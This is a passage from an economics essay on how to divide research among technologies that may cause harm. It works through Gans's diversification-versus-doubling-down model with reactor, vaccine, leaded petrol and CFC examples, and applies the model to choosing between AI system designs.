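# Research portfolios when technologies may do harm: diversification, insurance and AI investment

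## How research money is divided among technologies that may do harm

A research portfolio is the way a society, government or company divides its researchers or money among several technologies, called paths. A path might be a type of nuclear reactor or a design of AI system, and it improves as people work on it. The usual aim is to find the division that brings the most benefit for the money. This is harder when a path can succeed technically and then do harm, because research that improves a technology also helps it spread, and nobody knows at the start which path, if any, is harmful.

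The chemist Thomas Midgley invented both freon, for refrigerators, and the lead additive that stopped petrol engines from knocking. Freon led to the release of chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer, and the additive put lead into the environment. Governments eventually pushed industry towards substitutes that cost more at the time. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recounts both cases and adds one in which switching was much harder. After the Second World War, engineers could build power reactors around ordinary ("light") water or heavy water. Heavy water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer, but the developers of nuclear submarines chose light water, and private companies then built on that work. Except in Canada, light water became the leading path, the one research had advanced furthest, and heavy water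 became a lagging path. When fears about the safety of light water reactors grew in the 1970s, no other design was ready to replace them.

### Two designs, A and B

Suppose a country can build its power stations to either of two designs, A and B, and has a fixed number of researchers to divide between them. In Gans's notation, one successful round of research raises a design's quality, meaning the yearly value it delivers to its users, by Δ, say $10 billion a year. Each design may also hurt people who neither build nor use it, such as those who live downwind. Economists call this external harm. If a design is harmful, the harm it does is δ, say $15 billion a year. The probability that a design is harmful, given present knowledge, is μ, say 0.4 for each design, and whether one is harmful is independent of whether the other is.

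A harmful design that has advanced one step is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the country is better off switching it off. After two steps it is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so the country is better off keeping it running. Gans concentrates on cases where δ lies between Δ and 2Δ, because a further round of research can then make a harmful design worth keeping. Before anyone knows whether a one-step design is harmful, its expected harm is μδ = 6 and its expected net worth is 10 − 6 = 4, so trying it out is worthwhile on average.

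The share of researchers who work on a path is s, and h(s) is the chance that this share achieves the next step. Returns diminish because the first few people on a neglected design try the obvious ideas, and later arrivals get in each other's way. For example, if h(s) = √s, a quarter of the researchers have a 50% chance of success, half have about 71%, and the last quarter to join raises the chance only from 87% to 100%. Diminishing returns are a reason to spread research even when no technology may do harm. If everyone works on A, the country gets one step, while an even split between two paths gives 1.41 steps on average. So nobody in the debate proposes taking every researcher off a promising path. They disagree about which way, and how far, the prospect of harm should shift a division that is already somewhat spread out.

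The division also depends on who makes it. In the market allocation, researchers go where the private reward is highest, and neither they nor the firms that use their work pay for harm to outsiders. A power company that runs a harmful one-step design therefore counts the benefit of 10 but not the harm of 15. Economists compare this allocation with the choice of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts every benefit and harm to everyone. Real governments know less than the planner and have other goals too, but the planner's choice gives economists a standard for judging real choices.

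Knowledge of harm can arrive by two routes. Lab learning comes from research and testing before adoption. Learning by using comes from adoption itself, and Gans assumes that it is the only route: harm shows up, if it does, once part of the economy relies on the design. When a share I of the economy has used a design for a while and no harm has appeared, the chance of harm falls from μ to

μ̃ = μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)].

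If μ is 0.4 and half the economy uses the design, μ̃ is 0.25. If the whole economy uses it, μ̃ is zero. If nobody has used it, the chance stays at 0.4, so a lagging path that nobody has adopted remains as doubtful as it was at the start.

### Failed research and harmful success

People often confuse the risk that research fails with the risk that it succeeds and the product does harm. Funding several projects at once is a familiar way to reduce the first risk. If two teams each have an independent, even chance of making their design work, the chance that at least one design works is three in four, and the customer needs only one. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation, worked out when the US Air Force should pay for competing projects. The case was clearest where the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, engineers were very unsure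 which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

Those conditions have little bearing on harm. A failed prototype usually fails in testing, and the customer loses only what it cost. A technology that works but does harm can leave society worse off than before the research began, and the damage may appear only after years of use, when the rest of the economy has adapted to the product. A second design is also a less reliable fallback against harm. Passing its engineering tests shows that it works, which is enough in Nelson's problem, but it may be just as harmful as the first. Researchers who move to B to create a fallback also stop improving A, which the country may still need if B disappoints. Spreading research money may still be the right response to harm, but the case for it has to rest on something other than the arithmetic of parallel prototypes.

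### Three things called insurance

The word that comes up most often in this dispute is insurance, and it covers at least three different arrangements.

Insurance, in everyday use, means pooling risk. Spence and Zeckhauser, in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, describe an insurance contract as an agreement that the lucky will give resources to the unlucky once everyone's luck is known. This works when losses are many and largely independent. Among a thousand houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a year, about ten will burn, seldom fewer than four or more than sixteen, and the owners of the rest can cover the loss at a predictable price. Pooling doesn't work for a technology that a whole economy has adopted, because if the technology is harmful, there is no large group of luckier people to pay for the losses. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, a paper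 on how countries prepare for disasters, point out more generally that market insurance for entire countries is usually unavailable.

The two remaining alternatives are what *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) calls self-insurance, which reduces the loss if the bad event happens, and self-protection, which makes the event less likely. Some measures do both. In a later study of health insurance, *The Problem of the Uninsured*, Ehrlich and Yin (2012) count early detection of serious illness as self-insurance, since it makes the illness less severe, and diet and exercise as self-protection.

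Ihori and McGuire illustrate a whole country's choice with an island that floods. Without dikes the flood comes every other year, with six-foot dikes every sixth year, and with fifteen-foot dikes every eleventh. Building dikes is self-protection, while stockpiling food is self-insurance. Higher dikes make stockpiling easier because they leave more dry years between floods. To have 100 pounds of food ready, the islanders must put aside 20 pounds each dry year with six-foot dikes but only 10 with fifteen-foot dikes. A government that ignores this side benefit will build too little protection, and in the simplest version of the model, where stockpiling has a fixed fair price, it will build no dikes at all.

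Suppose the bad event is that A proves harmful. Research on B is then self-insurance, because it doesn't change the chance of that event but gives the country something else to run if it occurs. Another step on A is also self-insurance, because it raises the value of a harmful A from zero (the country would have switched it off) to 5. Safety research is self-protection if it makes A less likely to be harmful, which lowers μ, and self-insurance if it makes the harm milder, which lowers δ. These labels depend on how one defines the bad event. If it is instead that the country has no harmless design to run, research on B becomes self-protection, because it makes that event less likely. Loose discussions of hedging often switch between the two definitions.

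The distinction matters to anyone who dislikes risk. Suppose the country will run A whatever happens. Cutting δ from 15 to 12 lowers the expected harm from 6 to 4.8, and so does cutting μ from 0.4 to 0.32. A planner who cares only about averages has no preference between the two cuts. A risk-averse planner, for whom a loss hurts more the poorer society already is, prefers the cut in δ because it makes the worst case less bad. Ehrlich and Yin state the general rule that, for a risk-averse buyer, the last dollar spent on self-protection is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the last dollar spent on self-insurance does.

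### Option value

Option value, the worth of being able to choose later, once more is known, is a further reason to prepare for harm, even for a planner who does not dislike risk. Jinhua Zhao gives an example in *Real Options and Environmental Economics*. A project costs $84 and will pay either $5 or $15 a year, with equal chances, starting next year. At a discount rate of 10%, investing now is worth $16 on average. Waiting a year, and then investing only if the news is good, is worth $30. The planner is risk-neutral, meaning that only averages count, and waiting raises the average because the planner can skip the project if the news is bad.

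The same reasoning applies to the two reactor designs. Let A and B both stand at one step. If the country must commit permanently to one design today, it expects 10 − 6 = 4 from either, so having B as well as A adds nothing. Suppose instead that it learns which designs are harmful before choosing. With A alone, it gets 10 if A is harmless and switches A off otherwise, for an average of 6. With both designs available, there is an 84% chance that at least one is harmless, and the average rises to 8.4. Having B is now worth 2.4, without any assumption of risk aversion.

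Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, brought this idea into environmental economics under the name quasi-option value, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, has a short proof that it is never negative. Someone who chooses after the news gets the average of the best outcomes; someone who must choose before it gets the best of the averages. The average of the best can't be lower, since the late chooser is always free to do what the early chooser would have done. (An older concept, also called option value, does depend on risk aversion and can have either sign, which has caused a lot of confusion.)

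The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, says that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, a decision that cannot be undone, and a chance to learn. In a research portfolio, the main irreversible loss is time. If a country discovers in year ten that technology A is harmful, it can close its A reactors but cannot recover the ten years it could have spent researching B.

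Risk aversion adds a motive for insurance in the strict sense. Suppose one research programme yields 5 if A is harmful and nothing otherwise, while another yields 3⅓ if A is harmless and nothing otherwise. If μ, the probability that A is harmful, is 0.4, each programme yields 2 on average, and a risk-neutral planner is indifferent between them. A risk-averse planner chooses the programme that yields 5 when A is harmful, because society is poorer in that case and each unit matters more.

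Gans called the planner's reason for preparing against harm an "insurance" motive in the July 2024 version of the paper, but "option value" in the January 2025 revision. "Option value" is more accurate because consumers in both versions value each extra unit of output equally, so risk aversion plays no role. "Insurance motive" is still useful as a looser term for any reason to fund research because it raises what society has left if harm appears.

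### What counts as a path in AI

Gans took the idea for the model from the debate over AI, but A and B could be any two general-purpose technologies. Applying the model to AI requires defining the paths, and the boundaries between them are less clear than those between two kinds of reactor.

The most visible path is large general-purpose agents, which are built around one big model trained on very broad data and which plan, use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A rival path is non-agentic systems, which predict, explain or answer questions but pursue no goals and take no actions of their own. Another is formally verified systems, whose developers supply a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the system's behaviour stays within a written specification.

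These count as separate paths to the extent that research on one does little for the others, users could adopt one in place of another, and one could prove harmful while another does not. Two companies' rival agents, built in much the same way, fail the last test, so splitting money between them supports competition but provides little fallback. Even the better candidates overlap. Faster chips help all of them, and a programmer can turn a question-answering model into a crude agent by feeding its answers back to it as instructions and connecting it to tools. A proof covers only what the specification mentions, so a verified system may still do a kind of harm that its authors did not think to specify.

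There are four main views on how to divide research among paths like these. Supporters of diversification would give substantial research to more than one path, so that a usable alternative exists if the leading one proves harmful. Gans shows that the same wish for insurance can be a reason to double down, which means giving more research to a path known or suspected to be harmful so that its benefits come to exceed its harm. A third group would fund designs less likely to do harm and research that makes existing designs safer, whether or not this balances the portfolio. A fourth group wants society to slow a doubtful technology until it knows more. They accept the trade-off that *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes, in which waiting delays the gains and pressing ahead risks permanently scaling up something dangerous.

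## The case for spreading research over several paths

Supporters of diversification usually start from the risk that research fails, where the case for running several projects at once is easiest to check. They then extend that argument to technologies that work but do harm.

### Prototypes side by side

Nelson followed the RAND study with a journal article in 1961, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reviews its main example. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs on paper. Building and flying one prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests have a 0.4 probability of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 0.6 probability of revealing a poor one, which the Air Force can still finish, but for $100 million and 50 months.

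With a single prototype, the Air Force expects to spend 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million and to wait 58 months. With two at once, the chance that both are poor is only 0.36, so the expected cost is $88 million and the expected wait 50.8 months. The second prototype more than pays for itself because it often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. A third cuts the wait to 46.5 months but raises the cost to $90.8 million. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, which makes three the best number.

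Scherer objects that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. A sequence of up to three costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. The Air Force therefore gains mainly time from parallel work. Building two prototypes at once beats this sequence if a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. In Scherer's own calculations, combining the two approaches does best, with a batch of trials run in parallel and another batch if they all fail. Going from one batch to two raised profits substantially, while a third and fourth added little.

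The wartime American atomic bomb programme spent heavily to save time. In 1942 it was backing five ways of making fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and it took four of them into production. Experts changed their ranking of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 centrifuges were among the favourites, but by November 1942 the programme had cancelled the centrifuge plant.

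### Dividing a fixed number of researchers

In Nelson's example, the Air Force gets a second prototype by spending more, but a country with a fixed number of researchers can staff a second path only by taking some of them off A. Suppose that the chance of achieving the next step is h(s) = ½√s, half the chance in the earlier example, so that even a full effort can fail. With everyone on A, the chance of success is 50%. With an even split, each path has a 35% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, both fail 42% of the time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%.

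The gain comes from diminishing returns. If the chance of success rose in proportion to the number of researchers, so that h(s) = ½s, each half of the workforce would have a 25% chance, and at least one path would succeed only 44% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone worked on A. Splitting would do worse because both paths would sometimes succeed, and a country that needs only one working design gains nothing from a second.

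Where returns diminish this sharply, a small second programme captures most of the benefit. If only a tenth of the researchers work on B, A has a 47% chance of success and B 16%, and the chance of at least one success is 56%. Supporters of diversification can fairly say they are asking for little. However, this result depends on the square root, which makes the first few people on a path extremely productive. A reactor programme that needs a large test facility before its researchers can learn anything might get nothing from a tenth of the workforce.

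The 58% also assumes that the two paths succeed or fail independently. If both designs need the same new alloy and nobody can make it, both fail. Let p be each path's chance of success and ρ the correlation between the outcomes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the paths always succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success is 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p). With an even split and p = 35%, increasing ρ lowers this chance as follows.

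| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that at least one path succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.36 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 1 | 35% |

Once the correlation passes 0.36, the country has a better chance of getting one working design if it puts everyone on A.

### Choosing vaccines in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could wait for trial results before paying for vaccine factories, or pay early and lose the money spent on every vaccine that failed. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey, Kremer and colleagues (2021) worked out how many candidates a country should back in advance. The money was for manufacturing more than research, but funding several uncertain research paths involves the same kind of choice.

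In their model, which Ahuja, Athey and colleagues set out in *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), a candidate has to clear four hurdles. These are the probabilities that they assumed in August 2020:

- A vaccine against the virus is feasible at all: 0.9.
- The platform, meaning the broad technology, works: 0.8 for four types with a long record (viral vector, inactivated, attenuated and protein subunit), 0.6 for RNA and 0.4 for DNA.
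- The subcategory within the platform works: 0.8.
- The individual candidate works and its makers can produce it at scale: 0.5 if it is in phase 3, the last stage of trials before approval, 0.32 in phase 2, 0.23 in phase 1 and 0.14 before human trials.

Multiplying these gives a phase 3 vaccine a 29% chance of success if it uses a viral vector and 22% if it uses RNA. Candidates share hurdles, so their failures are correlated, most strongly between closely related candidates. If a government has already backed one viral vector vaccine in phase 3, adding a second from the same subcategory raises the chance of at least one success from 29% to 43%. Adding an equally promising vaccine from another well-tried platform instead raises it to 48%. Adding the RNA vaccine, despite its lower chance of success, raises it very slightly more than the second viral vector vaccine does, though both figures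 round to 43%.

A government that ranked candidates by their individual odds would miss this. Buzzacchi (2022) writes in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding* that many research funders do something similar. Review panels score proposals one at a time, and the agency funds them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Buzzacchi also warns against copying the methods of financial investors, who diversify to make their returns steadier. A public agency that pays for knowledge everyone can use is not necessarily risk-averse, so steadiness may be worth little to it. The case for the vaccine portfolio didn't depend on steadier returns. Backing more candidates raised the average benefit, because each month without a vaccine was so costly.

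For the United States, Ahuja and colleagues recommended 27 vaccine candidates, with enough capacity for 462 million courses a month, of which they expected only 98 million to be usable. Chile's best portfolio had 12 candidates and about two-fifths as much capacity per person. The American portfolio would have cost $170 per person and brought expected benefits of $923 per person. Half the budget would have paid for 18 candidates and brought expected benefits of $775 per person, so most of the benefit came from the early additions.

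They also tested the effect of stronger correlation by doubling the chance of failure at the subcategory hurdle and halving the chance at the candidate hurdle. The American portfolio grew to 30 candidates. This result is hard to interpret because the change also improved the candidates' odds. A vaccine that had not yet reached human trials went from an 11% chance of clearing those two hurdles to 34%.

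Vaccine development went better than the model predicted. Several leading vaccines worked, including those on the RNA platform, which no regulator had previously approved for human use. By early 2021 only one heavily funded candidate had definitely failed, a University of Queensland vaccine that its developers abandoned because it could cause false positives on HIV tests. Ahuja and colleagues concede that diversification had "so far not been critical", though they add that nobody could have predicted this. The larger shortfall was in production capacity. At the time they expected the United States to finish vaccinating in July 2021, and estimated that the capacity they had recommended would have brought this forward to March, a gain of $167 billion. They put the global gain at $1.14 trillion. Their work is a good guide to building a portfolio before the results are known, but the pandemic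 is weak evidence that countries most needed a wide choice of vaccines.

### A fallback for a harmful technology

Trials revealed the Queensland vaccine's side effect before the public relied on the vaccine. A technology whose harm appears only in use is a harder case. The two reactor designs from earlier are an example. A step is worth $10 billion a year, a harmful design does $15 billion of harm a year, and the chance that either is harmful is 0.4.

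Suppose that A has advanced one step and the whole country uses it, but it turns out to be harmful and the country closes its A reactors. If nobody has worked on B, and B takes ten years to develop, the country goes without $10 billion a year for ten years, even if B proves harmless. If B has already advanced one step, the country can switch as fast as it can build B reactors. This is Scherer's choice between parallel and sequential work. Waiting to start on B until A fails saves the money spent developing B if A turns out well, but delays the switch if it doesn't.

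B might also be harmful. If the country can find out only by running B, the expected gain from switching is $4 billion a year. There is a 0.4 chance that it will need to switch, so having B ready is worth an average of 0.4 × $4 billion = $1.6 billion a year. This is less than the $2.4 billion a year that having B ready would be worth if the country could learn which designs were harmful before choosing.

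A fallback can also change whether a country abandons a harmful technology. Suppose A has advanced two steps before its harm is discovered. It is then still worth 5, so a country with no alternative will keep it running, even though it continues to harm the people downwind. If the country also has a one-step B that it knows to be harmless, B is worth 10, and closing A becomes the better choice. This is probably the strongest argument for diversification, because a regulator can act much more easily when there is a substitute than when closing A would cause blackouts. Gans accepts that advancing a lagging path means less is lost by intervening when harm appears, and disagrees only about whether this is the best way to prepare.

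Spreading research also gives better information for the eventual choice. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a 1969 study by Abernathy and Rosenbloom, lists this as one benefit of keeping two approaches going, alongside preserving options and hedging against a bad result. When harm shows up only in use, it helps to split adoption as well as research. If half the economy uses B and no harm appears at first, the chance that B is harmful falls to 0.25. If A then proves harmful, the country can switch to B, which is now worth 10 − 3.75 = 6.25 on average instead of 4.

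Supporters of diversification generally want public money for the lagging path. Private researchers neglect technologies they cannot yet sell, as Acemoglu (2012) argues in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, so without that money, no one may develop a fallback.

### Reactors, petrol and refrigerators

The standard example of a country that needed a fallback and lacked one comes from nuclear power. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light water reactors largely to their early adoption and heavy development, and uses the case to illustrate a theory of increasing returns. In this theory, if a technology gets better or cheaper as more people adopt it, a design that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, even if it is worse than the alternatives. Increasing returns work against the diminishing returns that favour splitting research across paths. The next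 researcher on a crowded path may add little, but the path still becomes harder for the others to catch.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities went decades without ordering a new reactor of any design, but they kept most of their light water reactors running. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* attributes the failure to develop a safer reactor, even after severe accidents, partly to accumulated know-how that tied engineers to light water. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post on the same history, adds that commercial, institutional and regulatory ties can make it nearly impossible to change course.

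Those ties matter because a working alternative existed. Canada had commercial heavy water reactors running in Ontario by the early 1970s. But American suppliers, operators and safety inspectors were all organised around light water, so the Canadian design was far from ready for use in the United States. Research money alone might not have changed that. A fallback probably needs some customers, and suppliers and regulators who understand it, to be usable at short notice.

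Heavy water would not have been free of harm either. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a heavy water research reactor that Canada had supplied. People who consider light water the inferior choice are comparing a design whose faults are known from decades of service with designs that few countries ever built in large numbers.

Leaded petrol had a closer substitute. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the danger was known early, because several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. Engineers at General Motors had already tried alcohol to stop engines knocking. Yet lead remained in most American petrol until the 1970s, when new cars began to carry catalytic converters that lead would ruin. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped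 in 2021. The switch was manageable because refiners could make petrol without lead and drivers could buy it at the same pumps. The harm from switching late was mostly the lead that people breathed in the meantime.

The scientific warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came later, but governments acted faster. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and countries agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Manufacturers replaced them partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer. But CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so the damage continued long after production fell. The fallback was also harmful, because hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

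Gans notes that in both of Midgley's cases, regulation encouraged research on the alternatives before it encouraged people to adopt them. This makes the cases weaker evidence that a fallback must be ready in advance. Industry developed the substitutes under pressure, after the harm was known, and the change went fairly smoothly because the new products could replace the old ones without many other changes. Cars themselves are closer to the reactor case. Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and Gans points out that people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, yet drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. An electric car needs a good battery and somewhere to charge it, and for most of the century almost all the research went into petrol vehicles.

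The histories suggest that early diversification is most valuable where the replacement takes a long time to develop and needs its own equipment, suppliers and skills, but they can't establish how much a country should have spent on it. Acemoglu makes the general point that even several episodes in which more diverse research would have helped do not show that it was the better choice beforehand. People retell the history of light water because something went wrong, and they rarely write about fallbacks that a country paid for and never needed.

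### When a fallback is worth having

The fallback has to be good enough to use. With an even split and h(s) = ½√s, one round of research leaves B with no advance 65% of the time. Even if B does advance, it may be too far behind. If A has advanced two steps and is harmful, it is worth 5, while an untested B that has advanced one step is worth 4 on average. A country that has to make one final choice between them will stay with the harmful design, and the research on B will have made no difference. B becomes the better choice only if the country can test it first, or can try it and go back to A.

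The calculations above also assume that whether B is harmful is independent of whether A is. If whatever makes A harmful makes B harmful too, a one-step B is worth −5 when A is harmful, which is the situation the country developed B for.

The country must also be able to leave A. In the arithmetic, it lost only electricity when it closed a harmful design. In practice, it would also have to pay off power stations, retrain workers and overcome lobbying from an industry that wants to stay open. If these obstacles are large enough, the country will go on using A whatever it learns. B then protects nobody, and the researchers who developed it could have spent that time improving A.

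## The case for putting more research into a leading path that does harm

Researchers who develop a fallback could improve A instead, and Gans built a model to find out when improving A is the better preparation for harm. The two reactor designs show why it might be. A second step on a harmful A adds 5, because the country would have switched off a one-step version and got nothing. A successful round of research on B could add more or less than 5, depending on how likely B is to be harmful too.

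Doubling down makes A more useful but, unlike safety research, leaves the harm as it was.

### Sectors, steps and two periods

Gans's economy has many sectors, arranged from 0 to 1 by which path suits them. A sector at position i gets 1 − i units of output from each unit of A's quality, or i units from each unit of B's. The sector at 0 gets the full benefit of A and nothing from B. The sector at ¼ gets three-quarters of A's quality or one-quarter of B's, and the sector at ½ gets the same output from either path if the two are equally good.

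Harm scales in the same way as benefit, so a sector that benefits more from a harmful path also does more harm with it. If A has quality Q and does harm δ, a sector at position i that uses A adds (1 − i)(Q − δ) to the country's total. If every sector uses A, the total is ½(Q − δ), because the average sector gets half of A's quality and does half of its harm. Both paths can be in use at once here, unlike in the reactor example, where the whole country ran a single design.

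At the start of each of two periods, the researchers divide themselves between the paths. A share s works on A and raises its quality by Δ with probability h(s), while the rest work on B and succeed with probability h(1 − s). Each sector then chooses which path to use. The second round of research builds on the first, so each path's quality rises by zero, one or two steps of Δ in total.

Firms left to themselves compare only quality, so if A has two steps and B has one, every sector up to position ⅔ uses A. The social planner subtracts expected harm from quality to get each path's net worth, and drops any path whose net worth is negative. If the net worths a and b of the two paths are both positive, the planner has a share a/(a + b) of the sectors use A, and the country's total is

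½(a² + ab + b²) / (a + b).

Two harmless paths with one step each, for example, have a = b = Δ. Half the sectors use each path, and the total is ¾Δ, compared with ½Δ if only one path existed. A second path is worth having even when neither path does harm, because sectors that get little from the first can use it.

Neither path starts ahead and both are equally doubtful, so in the first period the planner and the market both split the researchers evenly. If h(s) = √s, each path then has a 71% chance of advancing. There is a 50% chance that both advance, a 41% chance that exactly one does, and a 9% chance that neither does. The harder decision comes at the start of the second period, when one path may be ahead. Gans solves this problem algebraically, and the figures below come from putting Δ = 1 and h(s) = √s into the formulas.

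### When nobody knows whether either path is harmful

In the main example of the July 2024 version, path A has advanced one step and path B none. Each path has an even chance of being harmful (μ = ½), independently of the other. The researchers must choose a path before anyone knows which paths are harmful, but the sectors choose afterwards, so no sector uses a harmful path that has advanced only one step.

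The planner needs to know what each possible result of the research would be worth.

- If only A advances, it has two steps. It is worth 1 if harmless and 1 − δ/2 if harmful, for an average of 1 − δ/4.
- If only B advances, each path has one step. There is a ¼ chance that both are harmless, which is worth ¾, and a ½ chance that exactly one is, which is worth ½. If both are harmful, the country uses neither. The average is 3/16 + 1/4 = 7/16.
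- If neither advances, the country has only a one-step A, worth ½ if harmless and nothing otherwise. The average is 1/4.
- If both advance, the value depends on which of them is harmful. At δ = 1.2 it is 1.17 if neither is, 1 if only B is, 0.68 if only A is and 0.40 if both are, for an average of 0.81.

Write v(2,0) for the value with two steps on A and none on B, and so on. The planner then chooses s to make this average as large as possible:

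h(s)h(1 − s)v(2,1) + h(s)[1 − h(1 − s)]v(2,0) + [1 − h(s)]h(1 − s)v(1,1) + [1 − h(s)][1 − h(1 − s)]v(1,0).

The best division depends on how large the harm is.

| Harm if a path is harmful (δ) | Value if only A advances | Value if both advance | Planner's share on A | Market's share on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.700 | 0.811 | 93% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 88% | 88% |
| 1.8 | 0.550 | 0.696 | 78% | 88% |

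The share of researchers that the market puts on A depends on what they can earn. Gans assumes that the previous version of a path is free for anyone to use, so developers can charge only for what the new version adds. If only A advances, its developers earn ½ in total. If only B advances, it has to compete with a free A of equal quality, and its developers earn ¼. Researchers on a path share its earnings equally, and they move between paths until the expected income per person is the same on both, which happens when 88% of them are on A. Harm to outsiders doesn't affect these incomes, so the market's share is the same for any δ.

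With this form of h, the planner would also choose 88% if neither path could do harm, so 88% is a natural baseline. (With many other forms, the market puts more people on the leading path than the planner would, even without harm.) The planner puts more than 88% of researchers on A when the possible harm is fairly mild, and spreads them more widely when it is severe.

The switch comes at exactly δ = 1.5. In a world without harm, a step on A alone adds ½ to the country's total and a step on B alone adds ¼. The possibility of harm reduces both gains. B's gain falls by a quarter, to 3/16, however large δ is, because the country won't use a one-step B that turns out to be harmful. A's gain falls to ¾ − δ/4, a cut of a tenth at δ = 1.2, a quarter at δ = 1.5 and two-fifths at δ = 1.8. So when δ is below 1.5, the possibility of harm weakens the case for researching B more than the case for researching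 A.

Gans proves that the switch comes at 1.5Δ for every rule of the form h(s) = sᵃ with a below 1, provided μ = ½. For a wider class of rules, the planner may put more researchers on A than the market does when δ is below 1.5Δ, but never does once δ reaches that level. The switching point also depends on μ. With h(s) = √s, it is about 1.3Δ if μ is 0.2 and about 1.7Δ if μ is 0.8, so the planner puts more researchers on A than the market does over a wider range of harms as both paths become more doubtful.

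In this example the leading path, A, always gets more than half of the researchers. Even at δ = 2, where a harmful two-step A is worth nothing, the planner puts 66% of them on A. A's share falls as δ rises, but it can fall and then rise as μ, the probability of harm, increases. At δ = 1.8 the share falls from 88% when μ is zero to 78% when μ is ½, then climbs to 92% when μ is 0.9. A moderate chance of harm makes a fallback more useful. When the chance is very high, the fallback is probably harmful too, and with only one step it could not make up for its harm, whereas A could if it advanced again. Gans writes that the planner wants to "advance the leading architecture further so that it can 'pay' for the harm".

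At δ = 1.2, putting more research into the leading path still leaves B with 7% of the researchers and a 26% chance of advancing. At this δ, moving from the market's division to the planner's raises the country's expected total only from 0.712 to 0.714, or about a quarter of one per cent. An even split would give 0.663. The July example is therefore a better argument against an even split than for subsidising the leading path beyond what the market already gives it.

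### When the leading path has turned out to be harmful

The July example starts from equal doubts about A and B, which is awkward. If A advanced in the first period and B did not, every sector will have used A, and under Gans's own assumption about learning by using, that would have settled whether A is harmful. Gans acknowledged in July that equal doubts were unlikely at this stage and used them as a simple place to begin.

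The January 2025 revision and the paper that Gans published that year in the *Journal of Public Economics* both start from what the country would know at that stage: it knows whether A is harmful, while B's probability of harm is still μ.

Suppose that A has proved harmful and δ = 1.2. With one step, A has a net value of −0.2, so the planner stops using it, and the country gets nothing if neither path advances. If A alone advances, the country gets ½(2 − 1.2) = 0.40. If B alone advances, the sectors must decide whether to use it without knowing if it is harmful, and its expected value is ½(1 − 1.2μ), which is 0.44 if μ is 0.1 and 0.26 if μ is 0.4.

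| Chance that B is harmful (μ) | Value if only A advances | Value if only B advances | Planner's share on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 35% |
| 1/6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 97% |

The planner favours the path that would be worth more if it alone advanced. A two-step harmful A is worth more than a one-step untested B when 2Δ − δ > Δ − μδ, which rearranges to

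μ > (δ − Δ)/δ.

At δ = 1.2 this threshold is 0.2/1.2 = 1/6. It rises with the harm, to 1/3 at δ = 1.5 and 0.44 at δ = 1.8, so the more harmful A is, the more doubtful its rival must be before the planner will favour A.

The column for A is the same in every row. The country already knows that A is harmful and has counted the full harm against it, so μ now describes only B, and greater doubt about B makes only B look worse. A country that has seen harm in A and strongly suspects that B would do the same therefore has little reason to start over with B, because it would probably end up with another harmful one-step technology that it had to switch off. This may surprise people who worry about technology in general and expect a country to hedge more when all its options are more doubtful.

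The original reactor numbers give the same kind of answer. A harmful two-step A is worth 5 there and an untested one-step B is worth 4 on average. The threshold is ⅓, so a μ of 0.4 is above it, and the planner puts 80% of the researchers on A. (The share depends only on the ratio between the two values, which is why the row for μ = 0.3 also gives 80%: 0.40 to 0.32 is the same ratio as 5 to 4.)

If a period of use had shown that A was safe, the planner would put 92% of the researchers on it when μ is 0.1 and 99% when μ is 0.4. Discovering that A is harmful lowers its share to 35% when μ is 0.1 and the alternative looks good, but only to 91% when μ is 0.4 and the alternative looks doubtful.

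The comparable situation in AI would be one where the economy already relies on large general-purpose agents, the agents have turned out to do harm, and nobody has used the rival design at scale. Gans's reasoning implies that doubts about the rival are a reason to keep improving the agents. This holds only if, as the model assumes, one more advance would add enough benefit to outweigh the harm and would not increase the harm.

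### When the two paths are level

About half the time, both paths advance in the first period, and half the economy then uses A while the other half uses B. Suppose A turns out to be harmful and B shows no sign of harm, so B's chance of being harmful falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

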